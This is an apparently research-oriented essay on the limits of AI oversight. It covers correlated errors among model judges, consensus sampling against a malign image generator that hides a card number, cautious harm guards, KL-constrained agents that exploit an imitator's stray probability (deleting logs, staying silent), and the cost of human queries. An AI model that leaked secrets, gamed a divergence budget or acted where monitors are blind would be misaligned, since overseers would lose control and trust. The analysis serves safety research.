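Two accurate models agree often for the simple reason that both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

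Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and checked the judgments against trusted labels. They converted the average error correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The table shows the results for four groups of judges on the same 400 comparisons.

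| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors correlate at 0.56, they err together on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. A rule that queried whenever the two disagreed would therefore prevent only about 40% of either judge's errors. Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent evidence but leads to more queries, because a judge that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 66% of the time must disagree on at least 26% of cases.

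Hossain and colleagues also tested a setup close to Kosoy's random starts. They fine-tuned two judges from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, more than the average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the equivalent number of judges by only 0.11. But both judges started from the same pretrained weights, so networks trained from scratch might differ more.

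Choosing models from different families does not reliably prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge had the most similar errors of any two different models, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different small models on estimation questions, and the errors were not measurably more similar within a family than across families. Averaging 14 or 15 models would have shrunk their bias almost fourfold if the biases had been independent, but the bias barely shrank in three of the four data sets. For forecasts on 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to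 0.3 among human forecasters.

Developers could deliberately select models that differ from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts differed by compressing them, because two texts with common patterns compress better together than apart. They then counted the wrong answers that pairs of models shared on ten separate benchmarks. The pairs whose texts differed most shared about half as many wrong answers beyond what chance predicts as the pairs whose texts differed least.

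These correlations hurt majority voting more than they hurt unanimity. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Answering only when all 15 agreed could therefore produce wrong answers on at most 1.6% of the questions, though it might seldom produce an answer.

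*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests unanimous answers from panels of medical models by showing each panel retrieved counter-evidence. The panels changed 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones. The test helps to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

All these studies counted unintended errors on questions with known answers. Deliberate errors by malign networks might overlap less if the networks have different goals and err at different times. They might overlap more if something in the shared data or training method makes every network malign, leaving no honest network in the ensemble to disagree.

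### Consensus sampling

Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir ask for less than an ensemble with an honest posterior. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, they assume that at least s of k given models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm treats each model as a black box that can produce an output for a given prompt and report the probability of any output. It repeats the following round up to R times:

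1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Ask all k models how probable that output is.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains.

Suppose three models are asked for a short program, and two of the models are safe. There are only three possible programs, and one of them, program C, has a hidden flaw that nobody could find by reading it.

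| Program | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Malign model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 60% |
| B | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 60% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.3% |

The algorithm proposes C in about a third of the rounds, when it picks the malign model, but almost always rejects it. The chance that one round returns a given program is the product of the last two columns, which equals the average of the two smallest probabilities. That average can't exceed the average over the two safe models, whatever the malign one does. Over R rounds, the risk of a bad output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every definition of "bad", so nobody has to specify one.

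The chance of abstaining after R rounds is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. Here Z is about 0.4. With one round, the algorithm abstains 60% of the time and returns C 0.1% of the time. With ten rounds, it abstains 0.6% of the time and returns C 0.25% of the time, within the bound of 1%. Picking a model at random would return C 33% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both risk and abstention.

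At s = 1 the rule uses only the smallest probability, as the deferring imitator does, so the malign model can block A and B completely. The imitator would query the demonstrator, whose answer would probably eliminate the malign hypothesis. Consensus sampling gets no such answer when it abstains, so the malign model can block it on every prompt.

With a safe majority this can't happen, as long as the safe models overlap. If the overlap is Δ, the algorithm abstains with probability at most (1 − Δ/s)^R. In the example Δ is 0.8, so the bound is 0.6^R. For long texts the overlap may be tiny even among harmless models. At Δ = 0.001 and s = 2, it could take about 1,400 rounds to bring the bound on abstention down to one half, and the limit on the risk would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

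Kalai and colleagues tested the mechanism with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. Two sources drew ordinary images for 30 prompts, while a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in images that looked normal. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the malign source put all its probability on its own image. The algorithm should therefore abstain half the time in each round, which fits these figures. The experiment did not test how often separately trained models would overlap.

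Other limits follow from the bounds:

- The risk multiplier is harmless when safe models almost never produce the bad output, as with a hidden number. It is useless for ordinary mistakes. If every model errs 8% of the time, ten rounds give a limit of 80%.
- Attackers would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, but some jailbreaks work on nearly every current model, and then there are no s safe ones for that prompt.
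- A response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, about 3.5 bits for ten rounds. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so it would not stop a malign model from leaking the 67-bit card number over 20 responses.

Similarity between models therefore raises the overlap, so the algorithm abstains less often, but it also makes it more likely that the supposedly safe models share a flaw.

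*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it abstains less often. Its sampler stores the outputs it rejects and can return one of them if every round fails. In one version, a coin toss decides whether it does this or abstains. With a single round and three models with no overlap, one of them malign, the original algorithm would always abstain. This version picks the malign model a third of the time, rejects its output, and then returns that output on half the tosses, so the risk of returning the malign model's output is one in six.

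### A guard that assumes the worst plausible case

A cautious learner can also check what another system proposes to do. Bengio and colleagues compare such a learner to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it never uses an estimate below the correct one.

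In practice the members are not equally plausible, and Bengio and colleagues give two ways to account for this. The first picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If the data are independent draws from one fixed source, the true theory eventually has more posterior weight than any other. After that, a different theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm, so the chosen theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof gives no figure for how much data this takes, and the draws are not independent if an agent changes its behaviour as it learns.

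The second version doesn't need this assumption. It takes the highest harm estimate in the top set, just as the imitator takes the lowest probability of an action. The probability that the estimate ever falls below the true risk is small if α is far below the true theory's prior weight. In the following example, a system proposes an action and the guard blocks it if its estimated risk is above 10%.

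| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average over all three theories is about 4%, so a guard that relied on it would allow the action. Theory 2 has the largest product and puts the risk at 30%. The top set at α = 0.05 contains theories 1 and 2 and also gives 30%, while at α = 0.01 it adds theory 3 and the estimate rises to 90%. Both cautious guards block the action, even though it is harmless if theory 1 is true.

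The exploding-game experiment compared these guards with one that used the average and one that knew the true theory, over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. With a strict threshold, the averaging guard had no explosions. With looser thresholds, the game exploded often, and the averaging guard generally earned less than the guard that knew the true theory. Even the guard that knew the true theory failed at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% risk overall. A guard that checks one action at a time needs a threshold well below the total risk its users can accept.

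A guard also depends on accurate records of harm. Under one theory, the harm signal means that harm has occurred. Under a rival theory, it means that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, the two make identical predictions, so no data can separate them. If the recording fails even once, the data favour the rival. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the top set and counting interference with the records as harm. The guard would then try to prevent the first interference, after which the data would count against the correct theory.

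Nobody has yet built such a guard with a trained network. Bengio and colleagues hope to train a network that estimates posterior weights directly, but they expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. The network would also make errors, and the system proposing actions might learn to find ones whose risk the guard underestimates.

### Staying close to an imitator

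Limiting an agent's KL divergence from an ordinary Bayesian imitator may restrain it very little. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues trace this weakness to the direction of the divergence. Training ensures that an imitator rarely rules out what the human would do, but not that it rules out what the human would never do. If the human never deletes the logs and the imitator gives deleting them a probability of 1%, the human's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that always deletes the logs diverges from the imitator by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is within a limit of 10 nats even though the agent's divergence from the human is infinite.

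The proof of the paper's main theorem shows where this stray probability comes from. For every program that predicts the human, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some simple event first occurs, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. These programs behave like malign hypotheses, though they have no motive, and data from before the event can't be evidence against them. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, over the rest of its life.

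More training data helps very little, because the agent needs only one simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, would be worse. Only the actions that are best for reward would then become more likely, even if the base model copied the human perfectly.

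In the experiment, the agent played a teacher and learned to say nothing. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, and each conversation was 256 tokens long. The teacher used most of its KL budget in its first few replies, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. Longer conversations with the same budget did not dilute the effect, so a large change in behaviour can produce only a small divergence per token. GPT-3.5, asked to compare transcripts, preferred the base model to the agent with a budget of 20 nats 89% of the time, and to the agent with 10 nats 85% of the time. This supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour the imitator hasn't ruled out while using little KL budget. It doesn't show that the best behaviour for reward is usually simple, which the theorem also relies on.

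The deferring imitator's minimum rule removes the stray probability. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In the logs example, the minimum is zero, so deleting them would exceed any finite budget. If no action fits the budget, the agent has to stop. Its designers can count an interrupted run as worth zero, which gives the agent a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

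They could not test this remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the deferring imitator efficiently. They see an ensemble as a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant parts of the posterior. Separately trained models share many errors, so a few networks from similar training runs would probably not meet that condition.

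## The price in computation and human time

A larger and more varied set of networks would cover more of the posterior but cost more to train and run. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this cost in an exchange with Cohen, but called it the least of the design's problems. A learner that needs agreement among N hypotheses costs N times as much to train and run as a learner with one, so a developer using 100 networks pays a hundred times what a competitor using one pays.

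N also has to be large enough that at least one of the N hypotheses is benign. That hypothesis must predict as well as the best malign one, or it will drop out of the set as data accumulates.

### Running many hypotheses at once

Cohen answered that a learner has to examine many hypotheses before it can pick out a good one, so the consensus rule only requires it to keep track of the next-best ones. Suppose a learner scores a million hypotheses on a million observations, which takes 10¹² predictions. For the next million decisions, following the best hypothesis takes another 10⁶ predictions, and consulting the best 100 takes 10⁸. The consensus rule adds about 0.01% to the computation used in the search, so Cohen is right for an ideal Bayesian learner.

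Neural networks don't get this saving. As Demski pointed out, training uses less computation precisely because it skips the explicit comparison of hypotheses. It adjusts a single network, so there are no alternative hypotheses to keep. Saving copies of the network from earlier in training would take little extra computation, but Demski gave several reasons why it wouldn't work. The copies would be similar to one another, so their agreement would mean little. The earliest copies would also be the worst predictors and would cause useless queries. And if the finished network contains a malign part, research on how networks develop suggests that its precursors were there from the start.

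N separate training runs do take N times as much computation as one. If each run had the same independent chance of producing a capable benign network, the developer would need 7 runs to bring the risk of having none below 1% when that chance is 1 in 2, 44 runs when it is 1 in 10, and 459 when it is 1 in 100. But runs on the same data are not independent. If there is a 5% chance that something in the data makes every run malign, no number of runs brings the risk below 5%.

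Demski also doubted that any single benign hypothesis would stay near the top. In his example, a learner imitates Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and much else. After a while, the top 100 hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each happens to be right about different quirks. The benign one is right about flowers and a malign one is right about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a large part of Sally's life, and the benign hypothesis drops out of the top 100, leaving only malign ones. If Sally has 20 independent yes-or-no quirks, random guessing gets them all right only about one time in a million.

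Cohen replied that a broad class should contain a benign and a malign version of every such guess, so a lucky guess about butter would help both equally. A learner that can propose new hypotheses could also combine the one about flowers with the one about butter. Cohen conceded that an efficient method of generating hypotheses might miss the benign version, and did not claim to have a method that reliably includes it. Cohen thought the theory had reduced the problem to extracting diverse models from a neural network, and that a few hours of failed attempts were no reason to give up.

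Christiano estimated the extra computation needed to run the hypotheses at about the malign-to-true ratio, and the top-set rule gives the same figure. If the malign hypotheses together have r times the weight of the true one, and the other hypotheses have dropped out, the true one holds 1/(r + 1) of the total weight. The caution parameter α must be no larger than this to guarantee that the top set includes the true hypothesis, and the set can have up to 1/α members. With α at that limit, each decision may take 33 model runs at a ratio of 32, and about a million at a ratio of a million.

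This is a worst case. If a single malign hypothesis holds all the malign weight, the top set has two members, whatever the ratio. The number of model runs per decision approaches r only if the malign weight is spread over many hypotheses, each with about as little weight as the true one. That case also requires the most queries. Each malign hypothesis in the set adds a model run to every decision until it errs and is removed.

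For some simple classes, the learner can check agreement without running the hypotheses one by one. In the road example, infinitely many sets of weights fit the first two observations, and algebra shows which costs they all agree on. Demski saw no comparable shortcut for deep networks. The shortcut would also fail for simple classes if malign hypotheses were included, because a rule that follows the linear formula until a chosen moment and then departs from it is not linear.

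### A day of questions

A system that makes ten decisions a second and defers to a person on 1% of them generates 8,640 queries a day. If each query takes one minute to answer, a day's queries take 144 hours, or 18 eight-hour shifts.

A question arrives every ten seconds and takes someone a minute to answer, so at least six people must be on duty at all times, which fills 18 shifts a day. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary, six people will fall further and further behind. In the simplest queueing model, about 36% of questions still have to wait with eight people on duty, and about 10% with ten. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock fills 30 shifts a day.

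The example also assumes that decisions keep coming while earlier questions are pending, as they would in a fleet or a stream of unrelated cases. A single robot that stopped for every answer would act for ten seconds and then wait for a minute, so it would spend six-sevenths of the day waiting and ask only about 1,230 questions.

The query bounds imply that the rate of questions falls over time, and how fast it falls matters a great deal. The table covers the year after a first day on which a system asks 8,640 questions.

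| How the total number of questions grows | Questions in the year | Questions on the last day | Shifts on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time | 3.15 million | 8,640 | 18 |
| As time^(2/3) | 441,000 | 806 | 1.7 |
| As time^(1/2) | 165,000 | 226 | 0.5 |
| Not at all after the first day | 8,640 | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses the growth rate of the bound proved for the deferring imitator. The bound's constant is far too large to predict actual numbers. Even at this rate, one person could handle the questions within a few years.

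The saving shrinks if the demonstrator's habits or the situations change enough to restart the learning. Quarterly restarts raise the total in the second row to about 700,000, and weekly restarts raise it to about 1.6 million, more than half the figure for a rate that never falls.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) shows such a rise on a small scale, with a robot that learns to wipe. When the expert always wiped in a straight line, the robot's uncertainty stayed below the level at which it asks for help. When the expert switched to a zig-zag, its uncertainty crossed that level about halfway through an episode, and the robot requested about 35 timesteps of human feedback in total. Two older methods learned the zig-zag less distinctly, probably because they requested less help.

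The deferring imitator might not query at all after such a change, because it never queries again once its top set contains a single hypothesis, and it learns only from queries. Cohen mentioned adding a one-in-a-million chance of a query to every step, though to blur any message that malign hypotheses might send through the timing of queries. At ten decisions a second, this would add about one random query a day. If the demonstrator's new habit affects one decision in a hundred, the learner would need about a hundred days to see it once.

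### People who have to be ready

A minute per answer assumes that the person already knows what is going on. Demski asked whether a human would always have to act as if driving the car, even with a very good autopilot, because a request might otherwise come while they were sipping a drink. Cohen suggested that the learner could look a few steps ahead and warn the demonstrator whenever a query was possible. The demonstrator would start driving in a simulator, and the learner would record only the action at the moment of the real query. A small team could serve many cars this way. False alarms would take up more human time, which Cohen considered manageable.

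Waymo's driverless taxis already depend on a small remote team, although they don't use a consensus rule. According to *Advice, Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (Waymo, 2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 cars, and less than two minutes of staff time per ride. If each request took a minute and every car were on the road, each car could ask for help about once every 43 minutes. At ten decisions a second, that is about one decision in 26,000, so deferring on 1% of decisions, as in the example, would need hundreds of times as many staff.

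Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered Senator Markey's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants step in. Network delays also differed between the companies, so each seems to decide for itself how slow an answer can safely be.

### How often trained systems ask

Much of the evidence on query rates in robotics comes from DAgger, a family of methods in which an expert supplies the right action in situations the learner reaches. The early versions that resemble a consensus rule, EnsembleDAgger (2019) and ThriftyDAgger (2021), train several policies and treat disagreement among them as a reason to hand control to the expert. ThriftyDAgger also hands over control when it estimates that the task is at risk.

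*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, October 2026) compared ThriftyDAgger with a method that ignores disagreement. A separate, pretrained model estimates the robot's progress on the task from camera images, and the robot calls a person when progress drops sharply or stalls. After two rounds of corrections, the robot's unaided success rate rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on four real tasks, for instance from 65% to 80% on stacking blocks. Each rate was measured over only 20 trials, so a single trial changes it by 5 points.

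In the comparison, each method's score was its success rate with human help divided by one plus the share of episodes in which a person took over. A robot that always succeeds but needs a person in half its episodes scores 0.67. After the two rounds, Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77 on the four tasks, and ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.42 and 0.56. Since no success rate exceeds 100%, a score of 0.59 means that people took over in at most 70% of episodes, and a score of 0.77 means at most 30%.

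ThriftyDAgger often called for help during attempts that were going well. Policies can disagree about harmless details, so a rule based on disagreement makes many unnecessary calls. Reward-DAgger avoids most of them by waiting for visible evidence of failure. The Reward-DAgger paper acknowledges that this limits the method's use where failures are hard to recover from. It would not protect against a malign policy whose first error is irreversible.

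Language-model agents usually ask when a single model judges that it lacks information. How often they ask varies widely, and agents that ask more don't reliably do better. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude in 23% and Gemini in none, but GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measured between 1.0 and 6.6 questions per task, depending on the model and the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.6 per task and passed 24% of the tasks. About 40% of its questions concerned real obstacles to the task, and its questions covered about 49% of all such obstacles.

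Agents often fail to ask when they should. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) corrupted the instructions in 2,250 episodes and let agents ask for the original. In 82.2% of the episodes, the agent never asked. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 episodes of a simulated science task that it had completed with the full instructions, and in 59 of these it never asked.

Other questions waste the person's time. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated. The answers could also mislead the agent, since 9% contradicted the task. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

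Training can make an agent's questions more useful. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask only relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's success rate on software tasks, about 37%, with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. But none of these agents consults a set of hypotheses, so a malign network trained to ask good questions could still stay silent before the one error it had planned.

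### Interruptions and tired answers

The time spent answering is only part of the burden of asking a person a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying a person, answering, and delaying each unfinished task. Several agents share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search old records for the missing information, do other work, or ask, and it can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first.

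Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure, the next search succeeds with probability 0.21, and after three, 0.08. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, since the person can answer while it works. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules.

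A consensus learner can't save much by searching its records, because malign hypotheses agree with the true one about everything in them. Only a fresh answer from the trusted source can separate them. The learner can still choose which question to ask first and keep working while it waits. When every open question needs a human answer, Wang and colleagues' policy is within a factor of two of optimal, although the proof assumes that every answer is correct.

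That assumption is doubtful when people are tired. The software practitioners discussed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approvals aren't good evidence of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so the user couldn't judge what it would do.

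A query asks a person to supply an action, which takes more thought than approving one, but fatigue should still affect the answers, so a high query rate can make them less reliable. If people answer carelessly 1% of the time, 8,640 questions a day produce about 86 wrong answers. The enumeration learner discards the true hypothesis at the first wrong answer, and the deferring imitator copies the 1% error rate.

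### Assumptions that reduce the number of queries

A learner needs fewer queries if the hypotheses share a simple structure and the right answers are clear-cut. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* gives bounds that show both effects. Its learner keeps a best current predictor and calculates how far any rival that still fits the past answers could differ from it on the new input. It queries only if a rival could change which action looks best. The margin of an input is the gap between the probabilities of the expert's most likely action and the next most likely. If every input has a margin of at least ε, the number of queries is at most on the order of

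(eluder dimension) · ln|F| / ε²

for a finite class F, ignoring some constants and logarithmic factors. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which the class can keep surprising the learner. For each input in the sequence, some hypothesis has been nearly right about all the earlier ones and is clearly wrong about this one. For linear rules with d features, it is on the order of d. For a finite class, it is at most |F| − 1.

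With a thousand hypotheses and a margin of 0.2, the formula gives about 1,700 queries if the eluder dimension is 10 and about 170,000 if it is 999. Halving the margin quadruples both figures. The learner needs fewer queries partly because it considers only the most likely action, which is also why the car in the driver example ran out of petrol.

Malign hypotheses push the eluder dimension to its maximum. If a thousand of them each match the true rule except on one input, and that input is different for each, then every such input extends the sequence by one. Adding them to a class of linear rules with ten features raises its dimension from about 10 to at least 1,000. The paper's lower bound uses a class of this kind, with 1,000 hypotheses. Over a million rounds, any learner that makes fewer than 1,000 queries on this class must sometimes make at least about 1,000 more errors than the expert.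 Clear margins don't help, because a malign hypothesis can have margins as large as the true one's.

Queries also help more when mistakes are easy to repair. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures this with μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a task with H steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the DAgger guarantee limits the expected loss to about μ · H · ln|Π|/n after n episodes, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With 1,000 steps and a million policies, limiting the loss to 1% of the maximum reward takes about 1,400 episodes if μ = 1. If one action can ruin the whole task, μ is 1,000 and the number of episodes rises to about 1.4 million. A malign hypothesis would choose the kind of action that makes μ large.

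A third approach restricts the adversary. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, the adversary can plant any number of inputs but doesn't control the rest, and the learner isn't penalized for answering "don't know" on planted ones. For a class of VC dimension 10, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* gives an upper bound of 60 on that learner's expected number of wasted abstentions. For the later learner by Blanchard and colleagues, the bound is two. Neither bound counts abstentions on planted inputs, but a person spends a minute on each of those too. If an attacker plants 8,640 disputed inputs a day, the learner may have a nearly perfect score and still create 18 shifts of work a day. Leaving these abstentions unpenalized suits the processor in the motivating example, which only has to wait until the program reaches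 the answer.

These bounds also allow a few mistakes, and a single mistake caused by a malign hypothesis may be enough to do harm. The bounds do not apply when the class has infinite VC dimension. This happens if, for every possible set of inputs, the class contains a hypothesis that errs on exactly those inputs, as the class of all programs does.

The problem is even harder when an attacker reacts to the learner. Blanchard and colleagues have a learner for this case that also works when it doesn't receive the answer after abstaining, but its mistake bound for linear rules with p features over T rounds includes a term of p⁵ · ln⁵ T. With 10 features and a million rounds, that term is about 5 × 10¹⁰, far more than the number of rounds.

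### Competing with systems that ask less

Developers might accept the extra computation and human time for a system that could do something no other system could. Commenting on Cohen's post, Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, objected that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, and that if some other approach produces superhuman systems, there will be a massive incentive to abandon imitation. Cohen agreed completely. He described the imitator as a solution for prediction, which an agent could combine with planning, as the pessimistic agent does. The pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor, but the theorems about it don't establish how quickly it stops deferring.

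Cohen's slides pointed to another route, Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. A person works on a hard question with the help of many copies of an imitator. A new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and copies of it replace the old ones as the person's helpers. After several rounds, the last imitator may be able to do far more than one person.

Shimi worried that the imitation would drift further at each round. Cohen said that the bounds should chain but would "definitely grow". How much they grow depends on the kind of error. If each round has at most a 1% risk of losing the true hypothesis, ten rounds have at most a 10% risk. An imitator that queries with probability 0.05 makes an action at most 1.05 times as likely as its demonstrator does, so after ten rounds in which each imitator copies the previous one, the factor is at most 1.63.

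Errors inside the team can grow much faster. Suppose every answer draws on ten helpers and one bad helper can spoil it. An error rate of one in a billion could then grow to one in 10,000 after five rounds.

Queries can also multiply, because the demonstrator in a later round is a person with helpers, and the helpers may send queries of their own. If each answer uses 10 calls to helpers that query 1% of the time, a query leads on average to 0.1 further queries one level down, which adds little. With 1,000 calls it leads to 10, each of which leads to 10 more, so after three levels one query has become more than a thousand.

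Kosoy thought the drift was manageable, because several rounds of imitation amount to one longer run. A developer can allow for them by making the learner more cautious, which adds only a limited burden. Kosoy was more concerned about realizability, because after enough rounds no hypothesis could simulate the team exactly. Kosoy hoped to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for worlds that no single hypothesis describes. Another commenter thought the scheme was fine in this respect but questioned starting from humans, because they have poor safety properties.

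Commercial products are moving towards asking users fewer questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on several subscription plans, its coding agent by default no longer prompts the user before each action. Instead, a classifier tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarizes a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users shift towards automatic approval but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

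Human intervention of this kind works against errors that look unusual before they do harm. A malign hypothesis gives no such warning, but the operators of a consensus learner would have the same reasons to have it ask fewer questions. Raising α would immediately cut the number of queries, and the learner's answers would be as good as before as long as every malign hypothesis kept predicting correctly.
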